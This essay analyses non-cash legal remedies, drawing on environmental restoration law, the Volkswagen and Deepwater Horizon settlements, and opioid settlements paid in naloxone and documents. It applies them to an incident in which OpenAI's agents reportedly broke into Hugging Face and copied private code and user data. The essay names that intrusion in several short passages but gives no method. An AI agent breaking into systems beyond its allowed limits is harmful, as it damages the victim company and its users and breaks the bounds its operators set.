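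Repair can also help with losses that are hard to price. One owner in Guidacres might insist that a parcel is worth $12,000 when the neighbours sold identical ones for $10,000. The owner may be bluffing or sincerely attached to the place, and officials can't tell which. They pay the market value, knowing it may be too much or too little. If the harm is a broken drain, a court can avoid pricing the loss by ordering a new drain.

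Repair in kind works only when the wrongdoer can give back what the victim lost. Nobody can undo the copying of Hugging Face's private code. If OpenAI gave Hugging Face something unrelated instead, a court would have to price both the substitute and the harm to decide whether the remedy was adequate.

### When the wrongdoer cannot pay

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to pay for the harm it might cause. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, explains that this weakens deterrence because a company can't lose more than it owns.

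Repair in kind can compensate a victim more fully when a company can't pay for all the harm it caused. A company that has caused $50 million of harm and has only $40 million left may own something that the victim values more than any other buyer would. Giving it to the victim would then repair more of the harm than selling it and handing over the proceeds. A promise of future services is riskier, because the company may soon close. Records are safer, because the company can copy them cheaply and hand them over at once.

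Neither repair in kind nor money is any use after a trillion-dollar catastrophe. Weil would require developers of potentially dangerous systems to carry insurance, and more of it as their models became more capable. A developer could not deploy a system unless an insurer or its own investors agreed to cover the risk. Trout also favours compulsory insurance, but warns that insured companies may take less care because someone else will pay. Trout thinks the best insurer would be a specialised one that covered only a few major developers, preferably one they owned together. Such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless governments intervene.

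### Price, cost and worth

Most remedies in kind are neither impossible to buy elsewhere nor an exact replacement for what the victim lost. To compare them with cash, it helps to keep four amounts apart:

- H is the harm to the victim.
- p is the list price of what the wrongdoer gives.
- c is what it costs the wrongdoer to give it.
- v is what it is worth to the recipient.

The gift compensates the victim if its value to them, v, is at least as large as the harm, H. It deters the wrongdoer adequately if its cost to the wrongdoer, c, is at least H, assuming the wrongdoer always gets caught. Neither condition depends on the list price, p, even though that is the number most likely to appear in headlines. Cash is appealing in large part because p, c and v are all the same.

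Suppose an airline's mistake costs a company that runs trade fairs $50 million, and the airline offers it free flights with a list price of $100 million. The table shows how the result changes with the circumstances. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Remedy | Cost to the airline (c) | Worth to the company (v) | Compensates (v at least 50)? | Deters (c at least 50)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
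| Flights the company can use | 40 | 60 | Yes | No |
| Flights it can rarely use | 40 | 35 | No | No |
| Cash of 40 | 40 | 40 | No | No |
| Usable flights, when planes are full | 100 | 60 | Yes | Yes, too much |
| Cash of 50 | 50 | 50 | Yes | Yes |

In the first case, the company ends up $10 million ahead, so it has no complaint. But the airline has paid only $40 million for a $50 million harm. A safeguard that cuts the chance of this harm by ten percentage points saves the airline $4 million a year instead of $5 million. If the safeguard costs $4.5 million, the airline won't buy it, even though it would prevent more harm than it costs.

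The flights cost the airline $40 million and are worth $60 million to the company, so providing them creates $20 million of value. The airline can't count this gain as making up for part of the harm, because it could have sold the company the same flights for $50 million without harming it first, and both would have gained.

One solution is for the airline to add $10 million in cash, which would bring its cost up to the level of the harm but leave the company with $70 million for a loss of $50 million. The airline could instead pay the extra $10 million to somebody else, since the amount a wrongdoer pays doesn't have to equal the amount the victim receives. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes a similar idea, that legislation could divert part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

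In the second case, the company holds most of its fairs in cities that the airline doesn't serve. The flights are now worth $35 million to it, but they still cost the airline $40 million. If the airline paid $40 million in cash instead, the company would be $5 million better off and the airline no worse off. A gift in kind is better for the victim than cash that costs the same only if v is greater than c.

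A victim's past spending gives some idea of v. If the company would have bought all these flights anyway, the gift saves it the full fare, so v equals p. If it would not have bought them at the list price, the flights are presumably worth less than p to the company.

The cost to the airline depends on how busy it is. When it has empty seats, it pays for extra fuel, meals and staff, which is $40 million here. When its planes are full, each free seat displaces a passenger who would have paid, so the airline loses the fare and c rises to $100 million. When its planes are partly full, c lies in between. The same reasoning applies to compute, which is much cheaper to give away when machines are idle than when customers or the developer's own researchers are waiting to use them.

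Scarcity therefore solves the problem of weak deterrence, but the airline gives up $100 million to provide something worth $60 million to the company. Paying $60 million in cash would have left the company just as well off and saved the airline $40 million.

### Coupons

Companies sometimes settle customers' lawsuits with coupons for their own products, and these settlements have a poor reputation. *A Damage-Revelation Rationale for Coupon Remedies* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 2005) describes the main complaints. The company and the customers' lawyers both have an incentive to exaggerate the coupons' value, since this saves the company money and earns the lawyers larger fees. The company may also raise its prices.

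Coupons can also lead people to buy things they don't much want. *The Deadweight Loss of Coupon Remedies for Price Overcharges* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 2008) found that when companies compensate overcharged customers with coupons, the waste from this extra buying could be comparable to the waste from the overcharging.

Polinsky and Rubinfeld's 2005 paper nevertheless defends coupons, as long as customers can choose cash instead. It draws on a settlement with Volvo that offered car owners four new tyres, $1,000 towards a new Volvo, or $500 in cash. In the paper's simplified version, the original tyres tend to fail on potholes, so city drivers suffer more than suburban ones. The court can't investigate where tens of thousands of people drive, so it offers everyone either coupons for four tyres, with a face value of $1,000, or $500 in cash. City drivers, who need tyres more, tend to take the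 coupons, and suburban drivers tend to take the cash.

This improves deterrence, because a company that did more harm pays more. Imagine two car makers with 100 customers each. The first has 20 city drivers and the second has 80. If the court awarded every customer $700, each company would pay $70,000. Suppose instead that customers can choose between $500 in cash and tyres that cost the company $900, and that only the city drivers choose the tyres. The first company pays $58,000 and the second pays $82,000. The second has a stronger reason to choose its tyres carefully, and the first has less reason to spend too much on precautions.

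The method works only if the people who suffered most also want the product most. That is plausible for tyres but doubtful for AI incidents, since a company that has just had to defend itself against a developer's agents may not want more of that developer's products. A court also cannot learn how losses vary among victims from the choice of a single victim.

Even so, a cash alternative would have been useful in the negotiations between OpenAI and Hugging Face. If OpenAI had offered a choice between the compute and, say, $40 million, and Hugging Face had chosen the compute, outsiders would at least have known that Hugging Face valued it at more than $40 million.

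## How does environmental law make polluters restore what they damaged?

American environmental law lets public officials claim money from polluters on the public's behalf and requires them to spend it on restoration. Lawyers call these claims "natural resource damages". The money doesn't go to individual victims, because paying each resident of a town for a poisoned park wouldn't get the park cleaned up.

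Several federal statutes allow such claims. The two most relevant here are the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980, or Superfund, which covers hazardous substances, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which covers oil. Both also require the polluter to pay for the clean-up. The claim covers losses that the clean-up does not repair, such as the birds that died and the fishing trips that nobody could take.

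### From the spill to the restoration plan

The procedure for oil spills is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Natural Resource Damage Assessments* (1996). It has five main steps:

1. Trustees decide whether they have a case. Trustees are officials of the federal government, states, Native American tribes or foreign governments who act for the public. They can go ahead only if the clean-up won't deal with the injury and some feasible form of restoration exists.
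2. They publish a notice, open a file of evidence that anyone can read, and invite the company to take part. The company can comment on the plans and may pay for studies, but the trustees make the final decisions and can remove a company that obstructs them.
3. They assess the injury, which means any "observable or measurable adverse change" in a natural resource or in what it provides. They normally have to trace a path from the spilled oil to the injured animals or habitat.
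4. They draft a restoration plan, compare it with the alternatives, and ask the public for comments.
5. The company pays for the plan or carries it out. Apart from recovering their own costs, the trustees can spend settlement money only under a restoration plan that the public has been able to review.

The trustees measure the injury against a baseline, the condition that would have existed without the spill. This may differ from the condition on the day before the spill. If a fish population was already shrinking, the company doesn't have to bring back the fish that would have disappeared anyway. Trustees estimate the baseline from old records, similar places that the oil didn't reach, or counts of dead animals.

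The rules also give trustees some advantages over an ordinary claimant. The company must pay the reasonable cost of the assessment, so a small state agency can afford to investigate a large oil company. If the trustees follow the rules, a court presumes that their assessment is right unless the company proves otherwise. The company can ask for a different assessment method, but it must pay the estimated cost in advance and promise not to challenge the results. Trustees can also begin emergency work before the plan is ready if waiting would make the damage worse.

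These rules don't help if the polluter is bankrupt or unknown. Trustees in Superfund cases could once turn to a public fund in that situation, but in 1986 Congress stopped them from using it for natural resources.

### Restoration cost or market value

Restoring a damaged place sometimes costs more than anyone would pay for the place. In 1986, the Department of the Interior issued rules for Superfund claims that limited what trustees could recover from a polluter to the cost of restoration or the lost value of using the resource, whichever was less. Ten states and three environmental groups challenged this limit, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 1989 in *Ohio v. U.S. Department of the Interior*.

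The court explained the department's reasoning with a damaged car. If your car was worth $5,000 before a crash and repairs would cost $8,000, you would do better to scrap it and buy a similar one for $5,000. To show why this reasoning fails for nature, the judges imagined a spill that kills a colony of fur seals. The department would have valued the seals at the market price of their pelts, about $15 each. But nobody can buy an equivalent living seal for $15, so the trustees could not have replaced the colony.

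The judges relied on the text of Superfund, which requires trustees to spend everything they recover on restoring, replacing or acquiring the equivalent of what the polluter damaged. It would be strange for Congress to require this but let trustees recover too little to finish the work. The settlement rules supported the same reading. A federal trustee can settle only if the polluter agrees to do what restoration requires, and a polluter would have no reason to agree if it expected to pay less by losing in court.

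The court accepted that the department could make an exception where restoration was impossible or its cost was "grossly disproportionate" to the value of the resource. German law and the International Law Commission's articles set similar limits. The department's mistake was to abandon restoration whenever it cost even slightly more than the alternative.

*Natural Resource Damages* (2011) argues that Congress accepted the economic case against spending $8 million to restore something worth $5 million, but doubted that anyone could measure the $5 million. Market prices leave out the value that people place on seals they will never see. If officials could measure the full value, the department's rule might have been acceptable. The Ohio decision is therefore most persuasive for things that have no good market price. It offers much less support for repairing a server when an identical one is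 on sale for half the cost of the repair.

The department took until March 1994 to issue revised rules, according to the later judgment in *Kennecott Utah Copper Corporation v. United States Department of Interior*.

### Making up for the wait

Even if a damaged marsh recovers fully, the public goes without a healthy marsh until it does. Trustees therefore distinguish primary restoration, which returns the marsh to its baseline, from compensatory restoration, which makes up for the loss in the meantime. Compensatory restoration usually consists of extra habitat nearby, and the trustees have to decide how much.

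One common method, habitat equivalency analysis, compares what the public lost with what the new habitat will provide. It measures both in services, such as food and shelter for animals, instead of dollars. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal trustee for coasts and oceans, explains the method with an invented spill in *Habitat Equivalency Analysis* (1995).

In 2000, oil covers 20 acres of marsh. Local experts regard grass shrimp as a good sign of the marsh's health, and the number of shrimp falls by half, so the trustees assume the marsh is providing half its normal services. Losing half the services of 20 acres for one year is a loss of 10 "service-acre-years". Workers replant the marsh grass, and the marsh recovers steadily from the start of 2002 to the end of 2009. NOAA discounts later losses by 3% a year, since people would generally rather have a healthy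 marsh now than wait for it.

| Year (selected) | Average share of services lost | Service-acre-years lost | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 50% | 10.000 | 10.000 |
| 2001 | 50% | 10.000 | 9.709 |
| 2005 | 28.125% | 5.625 | 4.852 |
| 2009 | 3.125% | 0.625 | 0.479 |
| Total for all ten years | | | 55.106 |

The trustees then find a poor piece of marsh nearby that provides 25% of the services of a healthy one. Planting and regrading would raise this to 100% between 2002 and 2011, and NOAA assumes that it would stay there for ever. After the same discounting, each acre would provide 21.015 more service-acre-years than if nobody had touched it. The polluter therefore owes:

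55.106 ÷ 21.015 = 2.62 acres

The company has to replant the original 20 acres and improve another 2.62 acres. It can pay the trustees to do the work or do it itself to their standards.

The result is less precise than it looks because about 86% of the gain from each acre comes after 2011 and depends on the improved marsh lasting forever. If the marsh disappeared at the end of 2031, each acre would provide only about 11 service-acre-years, and the company would owe about 5 acres. Milon and Dodge (2001), in *Applying habitat equivalency analysis for coral reef damage assessment and restoration*, likewise warn that choices in applying the method can dramatically change the scale and cost of restoration.

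The method also requires that a unit of service is worth the same at both sites. This can fail because of location, since a marsh that traps sediment is more useful upstream of shellfish beds than beside a fast river. It can also fail when the damage is very large, because what remains becomes more valuable. NOAA points out that an extra salmon in Alaska matters more when the harvest has failed than when salmon are plentiful.

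### Deepwater Horizon

The largest test of this system began in April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. According to the Texas Trustee Implementation Group's *2026 Annual Public Meeting* (2026), 3.19 million barrels of oil escaped over 87 days.

A year after the Deepwater Horizon spill, BP agreed to provide $1 billion for early restoration, before settling the full claim. A federal court entered the main consent decree on 4 April 2016. According to CleanTechnica (2025), the settlement totaled $20.8 billion, with up to $8.8 billion for natural resources, including the initial $1 billion. The trustees receive the rest of the natural resource money in payments every April from 2017 to 2031 (Deepwater Horizon Trustee Council, 2026).

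By the end of 2025, the trustees had received $5.54 billion, including interest. They had allocated $3.34 billion of this to 384 projects, the Deepwater Horizon Trustee Council's *2025 Annual Reports* (2026) show, and had spent $2.44 billion. The Deepwater Horizon Trustee Council breaks these sums down by purpose:

| Purpose (selected) | Allocated, $ million | Spent, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Wetlands and coastal habitats | 1,803 | 1,404 |
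| Recreation | 407 | 333 |
| Birds | 282 | 166 |
| Administration and planning | 136 | 122 |
| Water quality (all in Florida) | 130 | 11 |
| Deep-water seabed life | 117 | 99 |
| Sea turtles | 106 | 60 |
| Monitoring and adjusting projects | 103 | 70 |

More than 15 years after the explosion, the trustees had spent less than 30% of the money that the settlement could provide. The payment schedule explains only part of the delay, because they were also holding $2.2 billion that they had not yet allocated. Public consultation probably doesn't explain much of the rest, since federal rules call for comment periods of a month or two on each plan.

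Florida had allocated only 6% of the $300 million it had for water quality by June 2024, Courthouse News reported, while most of the money it had committed went to recreation. By the end of 2025, it had allocated much more to water quality but had spent little of that money. Recreation may have come first because building a boat ramp is presumably easier than cleaning up a river.

The restoration has produced results. In Texas, builders recently completed six islands for nesting birds, and the trustees bought 138 acres of habitat on Galveston Island, according to the council's factsheet *Texas Restoration Area* (2026). Other work has barely started. In the year to June 2026, the trustees approved a $210 million plan for sea turtles and fish and finished planning the restoration of 2,400 acres of the Chandeleur Islands, according to another factsheet, *Open Ocean Restoration Area* (2026).

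The settlement also helped pay to rescue more than a thousand sea turtles from the Texas coast in January 2026, which the trustees describe in *Texas Restoration Project Aids in Recent Sea Turtle Rescue* (2026). These turtles had been stunned by cold weather, not harmed by the oil. But rescuing them is a reasonable kind of compensatory restoration, since nobody can revive the turtles that the oil killed and a turtle saved from the cold is a close substitute.

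It is harder to tell whether the Gulf has returned to its baseline. Project counts, acres and dollars measure how much work the trustees have done. A new island gives birds somewhere to nest, but there may still be fewer birds than there would have been without the spill.

The *Exxon Valdez* case was settled sooner, in 1991, two years after the tanker ran aground in Alaska. The parties settled for hundreds of millions of dollars (Dunford 1992, *Natural Resource Damages From Oil Spills*). An early settlement lets restoration begin, but the trustees have to agree on an amount before they know about any damage that appears slowly. BP's first $1 billion seems a good compromise, because work could start while the trustees were still determining what else BP owed.

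### Europe's stronger rule and weaker practice

The European Union's *Directive 2004/35/EC* (2004), usually called the Environmental Liability Directive, requires similar work from companies that damage water or protected wildlife. It divides the work into three kinds:

- Primary remediation returns the damaged site to its baseline, or towards it.
- Complementary remediation improves another site when the first can't fully recover.
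- Compensatory remediation makes up for what the public loses while it waits.

An Italian case involved both complementary and compensatory remediation. Solvents discharged from an industrial site had spread through 14 square kilometres of groundwater by 2017, and the authorities concluded that nobody could clean the deep aquifer. They required polluted water elsewhere in the region to be cleaned up as complementary remediation, and other groundwater to be protected as compensation for the lost supply. They used an equivalency analysis to decide how much complementary work to require. The work was still under way in July 2026, when the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 2004/35/EC* (2026) described it.

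The Commission considers complementary and compensatory remediation the directive's main innovation, but governments seldom use the directive. Member states reported 1,388 cases between 2007 and 2013 and only 599 from then until the end of 2021. Fifteen countries reported five cases or fewer across both periods. The Commission concluded that the directive had "low effectiveness".

The fall in numbers is weaker evidence than it appears. Hungary alone went from 563 cases to 15, partly because its officials started checking whether cases fell under the directive, and some countries counted only the last few years of the second period. A comparison with other pollution cases is more convincing. Danish municipalities recorded 3,114 incidents of environmental damage in about three years, while Denmark has reported one case under the directive since 2008. Many of those incidents were presumably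 too small to qualify, but it would be surprising if all but one were.

Cost is one likely reason. A French government paper from 2010 estimated that remediation after a factory fire that released pesticides would cost just over €10,000 under ordinary national law and €4 million under the directive. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to argue that the directive doesn't apply, and its definitions give them many opportunities to do so. Authorities in several countries decided that "water damage" had to affect an entire river or lake, as officially mapped, so the same spill could count in one country and not in another. The Commission published guidelines against this interpretation in 2021, but Spain has continued to use it in some cases.

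The American trustees have been slow to spend their money, but they did get it. A duty to restore achieves little if the authorities can deal with the same damage under a cheaper law.

### Volkswagen and Electrify America

Some pollution blows away before anyone can clean it up. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars from the 2009 to 2016 model years with software to cheat on emissions tests (California Air Resources Board, 2026). By the time the authorities found out, the cars had already released the excess pollution, so the remedy had to prevent other pollution instead.

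In October 2016, a federal court entered a consent decree that required Volkswagen to fund a mitigation trust. States could use the trust to pay for projects, such as replacing old diesel buses, that reduced emissions of nitrogen oxides, the pollutant that Volkswagen's software had concealed. This resembles compensatory restoration, since preventing a tonne of pollution from buses can make up for a tonne that cars emitted.

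Volkswagen also had to invest $2 billion over ten years in promoting zero-emission vehicles, mainly by building chargers. It created a subsidiary, Electrify America, to do this. Electrify America's *Our Investment Plan* divides the money into $800 million for California and $1.2 billion for the rest of the country, in four 30-month cycles.

The obvious complaint is that the penalty gave Volkswagen a business. Volkswagen owned the chargers, which also made its electric cars easier to sell. In 2022, Volkswagen and the engineering company Siemens invested another $450 million in Electrify America at a valuation of $2.45 billion, according to Electric Cars Report's *Volkswagen and Siemens invest in Electrify America’s ambitious growth plans* (2022). If the valuation included the new money, the existing business was worth about $2 billion, as much as the decree required Volkswagen to spend on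 it over the decade. By that valuation, this part of the penalty may have cost Volkswagen very little.

Still, the public got its chargers and had some say in where the money went. Krivevski (2017) reported that the first national plan followed 484 public submissions, and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found it consistent with the settlement. California's regulator reported in 2024 that its staff had reviewed the fourth plan for the state, and it published the plans for comment. The chargers also serve other manufacturers' cars, which limits Volkswagen's advantage. By the end of 2025 the network had more than 5,600 chargers in North America, and drivers had used them over 20 million times that year, according to company figures that EVMagz reported.

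The business may not have been so valuable either. The Autopian's *Volkswagen EVs Can Now Charge at Tesla Stations* argues that Tesla has won the contest over charging, and that Volkswagen's decision to open Tesla's network to its own customers reflects badly on Electrify America. The company also had to update its commitments to California on maintaining the chargers in November 2024, according to the regulator's *VW ZEV Investments*.

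Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different purposes. The reply shows that drivers benefited, but that doesn't make the investment a good deterrent. Deterrence depends on the cost to Volkswagen after subtracting whatever it got back. The settlement could have deterred Volkswagen and still given drivers the chargers if it had required the company to hand the network to a trustee, or to sell it and give up the proceeds.

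### Projects in place of penalties

Polluters often agree to much smaller projects, called supplemental environmental projects. A company that has broken the law offers to do something useful for the environment as part of its settlement with the government, usually hoping for a lower penalty. For example, it might fit filters to school buses in a town where its factory polluted the air. A penalty would go to the US Treasury (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Environmental Justice Tracker*, 2025), so the town might get nothing from it.

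Federal policy on these projects has changed with almost every administration since 2017:

- In June 2017, Attorney General Jeff Sessions prohibited settlements that paid outside organizations the defendant had not directly harmed. Winston & Strawn's *New DOJ Policy Clouds Future Use of Supplemental Environmental Projects* (2017) lists three exceptions, including one for payments that directly remedy the harm in the case.
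- In December 2020, the Justice Department turned the policy into a regulation that expressly covered supplemental environmental projects, according to a later history by the Department of Justice (2024).
- In May 2022, Attorney General Merrick Garland allowed the projects again. Law360 reported the conditions, which included a "strong connection" to the violation and a ban on the department proposing who should receive the money.
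- On 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew Garland's policy in the Department of Justice's *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Third-Party Settlements* (2025). Settlements should no longer require payments to outside organizations that were "neither victims nor parties", except in limited circumstances.

Opponents of these payments worry that officials will direct money to organizations they like instead of sending it to the Treasury for Congress to spend. The sums can be large. Taft's *Department of Justice Ends Controversial Third-Party Settlement Practice* cites $350 million from BP's plea agreement over Deepwater Horizon. In his memo, *Guidelines and Limitations for Settlement Agreements Involving Payments to Non-Governmental Third Parties*, Garland defended the projects as a way to help the communities most harmed by the violations. His conditions seem a reasonable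 safeguard against favouritism, since they barred the department from choosing the recipient or approving a project unrelated to the offence.

Lawyers still disagree about how much the 2025 memo prohibits. LexBlog suggests that it could still allow payments that compensate victims or deter violations. In May 2026, Raw Story's *Pam Bondi may have doomed Trump's slush fund*, relaying the New York Times, reported that the restrictions might obstruct a $1.8 billion federal fund for people who say the Justice Department mistreated them under President Biden.

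The memo doesn't prevent payments to public trustees, who are government officials, and it doesn't apply to private settlements, so OpenAI and Hugging Face could agree to any terms they liked. But if the Justice Department settled a case against an AI developer, it could probably require the developer to pay a company that its agents had attacked. It would find it much harder to make the developer pay volunteers who maintain software that the agents never touched.

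### Applying this to AI incidents

The trustee is probably the most useful idea to borrow. Hugging Face's users lost private data in the break-in, but nobody negotiated with OpenAI on their behalf. A trustee could have done so, and could have held any money or compute for the users even after Nvidia agreed to buy the company. The rules about evidence would also help, because OpenAI chose which extracts from its agents' traces to publish, whereas an oil company cannot decide what goes into the public file.

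Equivalence works for some losses. Suppose the clean-up took Hugging Face's engineers away from their normal security work for 3,000 hours. If OpenAI lent engineers who knew the systems less well and did two-thirds as much per hour, it would owe 4,500 hours. Both the loss and the repayment are measured in security work, so nobody has to put a price on it. But the method can't justify the $100 million of compute, because Hugging Face hadn't lost any compute.

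The benefits of a digital remedy are also unlikely to last as long as those of a marsh. Most of the credit in NOAA's example comes from services provided more than a decade after the spill. A security tool may be obsolete in two years, so a developer would have to provide much more at the start to make up for the same loss.

The baseline is the most difficult part to transfer to AI incidents, because it would be very hard to say how secure Hugging Face would have been without the incident. Trustees can compare an oiled marsh with a clean one along the coast, and both will change fairly slowly. Hugging Face has no unaffected equivalent to compare it with, and its software changes all the time, as do the abilities of the people and AI systems that might attack it. If it suffers fewer intrusions next year, the cause could be OpenAI's help, Hugging Face's own repairs, or a change in what attackers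 want.

Restoring Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems to their baseline would leave them open to the same attack, whereas a marsh restored to its baseline is healthy. A useful remedy has to make the systems more secure than they were, and restoration law has no method for calculating how much of that added security the developer should pay for.

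## What did drug makers hand over besides money?

Overdose deaths cannot be undone, so American governments that sued over the opioid epidemic asked mostly for abatement, meaning treatment, prevention and other work to reduce the continuing harm. Mulvihill (2026), in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve after judge approves its criminal*, links the epidemic to more than 900,000 deaths since 1999 and puts the settlements with drug makers, wholesalers and pharmacies at more than $50 billion. Many of the lawsuits relied on public nuisance, a legal claim for harm to the public as a whole.

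The drug makers owe mostly cash. Some also supplied medicine, internal documents or data, whose worth ranged from a small fraction of the stated value to far more than the accompanying cash.

### Naloxone at $125 a kit

Naloxone, best known by the brand name Narcan, reverses an opioid overdose and usually comes as a nasal spray. In 2022 Teva, an Israeli company that makes a generic version, agreed to pay American states and local governments up to $4.25 billion over 13 years. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Opioids Maker Teva Agrees to $4.25 Billion Settlement*, each state could take a share of either $1.2 billion worth of naloxone or $240 million in cash.

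The gap comes from the price the parties put on each kit. The *Teva Global Opioid Settlement Agreement* (2023), hosted by the National Association of Attorneys General, values a kit at $125, its wholesale acquisition cost, which is a list price before discounts. At that price, $1.2 billion comes to 9.6 million kits. A state that prefers cash gets 20% of the list price, or $25 for each kit it gives up.

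Two smaller manufacturers, Amneal and Hikma, later settled on similar terms. Their agreements are in two National Opioid Settlement documents, both titled *Settling States Plan for Acceptance and Delivery of Settlement Product* (2025 and 2026).

| Company | Value at list price | Kits | Cash offered per kit | When the cash arrives | Value at $24 a kit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teva | $1.2 billion | 9,600,000 | $25 | Five-sixths in the years the kits would have come, the rest in years 12 and 13 | $230 million |
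| Amneal | $177.4 million | 1,419,200 | $31.25 | Years 7 to 10 | $34 million |
| Hikma | $34.7 million | 277,763 | $25 | By May 2027 | $6.7 million |

The last column uses the price Amneal agreed in 2024 to charge California. Filter's *The Opioid Settlements Being Paid in Naloxone Don’t Quite Add Up* points out that Amneal was offering the same spray in its settlement at $125. Prices had fallen quickly. Public health groups paid $75 for a kit of Narcan until 2021, when Teva launched the first generic version. By spring 2024, they paid $41. Hikma's agreement still used $125 in February 2026.

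If $24 covers Amneal's costs, supplying every kit would cost the company at most $34 million. The kits' list price is at least five times that, so it is almost useless for judging how strongly the settlement deters other manufacturers. Totals that add goods at list price to cash have the same problem. In a memo to Columbia County, Oregon, lawyers describe nine later opioid settlements as worth "nearly $1.2 billion in cash and product", but readers can't judge that total without knowing how the lawyers priced the product.

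### What the states chose

At least three states chose Teva's naloxone. Washington was to receive 54,120 kits over two years, according to its Attorney General's Office. That is the maximum the agreement allowed it. Hoptown Chronicle's *First shipment of opioid overdose reversal drug arrives in Kentucky* reported that Kentucky was due more than 23,000 units a year, which is about its maximum. The Arizona Attorney General's Office announced 55,000 units, roughly two years of Arizona's share.

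Taking the kits looks like a sensible choice for the first two years. At $41 a kit, $25 would have bought only three-fifths of one. At $24, it would have bought slightly more than one, and a state could have spent the money on something else instead. The states' choice shows only that they valued a kit at more than $25, not that they valued it at anything like $125.

Teva's agreement lets states choose again every two years, and they have until 1 January 2027 to decide about 2028 and 2029. This is useful in a ten-year deal for a product whose price keeps falling. Teva promised a fixed number of kits rather than a fixed value, so without the option to choose again, the states would bear the whole risk of the falling price.

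Amneal's cash option is worth less than its face value because the money comes later. A state gets spray kits in the first four years unless it chooses cash, which arrives about six years later on average. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that delay reduces the value of $31.25 to about $23, which is less than California pays for the spray.

Filter argues that states should take the cash anyway and buy injectable naloxone, which is much cheaper than any spray. By its estimate, Amneal's maximum cash payment could buy the equivalent of more than 10 million injectable kits, compared with about 1.4 million kits of spray. It concedes that programmes should stock both, since needles put some people off. One spray may well be worth several injections if a frightened relative would use only the spray.

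Free goods also create work for the recipient. A state has to forecast its needs a year ahead, and it permanently loses any kits that it forecasts but doesn't order. It must then store the kits and distribute them to people who use drugs before the kits expire. Washington already had a mail-order programme that could send kits to remote areas free of charge. A state without such a programme would have got less out of the same delivery.

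A state that bargained alone could end up with a very different amount of medicine than a state under the national agreement. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Rhode Island's 2022 settlements included a million naloxone sprays and 67,000 bottles of Suboxone, an addiction treatment, over ten years. New Hampshire, which has more people, could get at most about 135,000 sprays from Teva under the national agreement. But a million sprays is nearly one for every Rhode Island resident, so the last few hundred thousand are probably worth much less to the state than the first.

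Settling with free products may also hurt competitors. Before the naloxone deal, Teva had offered to settle by giving away addiction medicine. Citeline's *Legislators Seek US FDA Input On Teva Proposed Opioid Settlement* reported that members of Congress feared this would disrupt supplies from other manufacturers. A company that can't compete with a free product may stop making its own, which would leave patients dependent on the wrongdoer.

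### Thirty million documents

Delangue's request for the agents' traces also has a precedent in the opioid cases. Several companies had to publish their internal records, and in March 2021 the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Johns Hopkins University launched an archive to hold them. The archive's *About the UCSF-JHU Opioid Industry Document Archive* (2026) describes its purpose as helping people understand the causes of the epidemic and prevent similar harm.

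The archive grew one legal case at a time. The consulting firm McKinsey had to release more than 114,000 documents under a $573 million settlement with 47 states and other governments. The documents show how McKinsey advised opioid makers on raising sales while public anger about the epidemic was growing, according to India Education Diary's *UCSF*. Kurtzman (2022), in *Opioid Industry Archive Releases 1.4M Documents from Leading Opioid Maker*, announced a much larger batch of 1.4 million documents from Mallinckrodt, a bankrupt manufacturer of generic opioids. Glantz (2022), in *Here’s an approachable introduction to the growing collection of industry insider documents*, counted 1,526,747 documents in the collection that May, so about nine-tenths came from Mallinckrodt.

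By April 2026 the archive held over 16 million pages, according to HIFA's *Opioid drugs (41) What is the role of the pharmaceutical industry* (2026). Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, and its owners, the Sackler family, have agreed to release more than 30 million documents. If these are as long on average as the documents in the 2022 collection, they will add about 150 million pages.

Somebody has to screen the documents before they become public, because companies can generally withhold trade secrets and correspondence with their lawyers, and details that would identify patients must be removed. The company that wrote the documents often does much of this screening, under terms it negotiated with the states, and it has an interest in interpreting the exceptions broadly. Purdue's settlement provides some outside supervision. A Disclosure Oversight Board at UCSF will include the state's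 lawyers, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Minnesota to receive $59M more in opioid settlement dollars* (2026).

A team led from Johns Hopkins has already used the archive to trace how opioid companies supported five common and inaccurate claims about their products, including that the drugs weren't addictive. ScienceBlog's *Study Details Misuse of Scientific Publications by Opioid Industry* reports that the companies relied on 15 key articles, some of them only letters or case reports, and that more than 3,600 documents in the archive cited these articles to back the claims. Medical journals alone could not have revealed this, because the sales material wasn't public. The study can't show whether the archive has prevented any harm, and it would be hard to design one that could.

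The model for the archive was a collection of tobacco documents. In 1998 the largest American cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. It required them to post internal documents from the litigation on their own websites for a limited period and to fund a new anti-smoking charity, the American Legacy Foundation (now Truth Initiative). In 2001 the foundation gave UCSF $15 million to set up a permanent library, which started with 40 million pages, according to UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This meant the documents would stay available after the companies' obligation to host them ended. Researchers have used the collection in more than a thousand publications.

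An archive costs very little compared with the cash in these settlements, but it can be delayed if the settlement that requires it fails. An earlier Purdue settlement also required the company to publish documents. When the Supreme Court rejected that settlement in 2024 over a question unrelated to the documents, the requirement was lost too, and researchers had to wait for the parties to negotiate a new deal.

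### Trial results

The most productive disclosure remedy may be the one GlaxoSmithKline accepted in 2004. That June, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the drug maker for concealing unfavourable trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children and teenagers. The company denied wrongdoing but settled in August, agreeing to pay just $2.5 million and to publish summaries of its clinical trial results online for Paxil and its other drugs.

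Because the settlement covered more than Paxil, the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski were able to use the online register in 2007 to investigate Avandia, the company's diabetes drug. They pooled 42 trials, many never published in a journal, and found that patients who took Avandia had 43% higher odds of a heart attack. In 2010 European regulators suspended the drug and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) severely restricted it.

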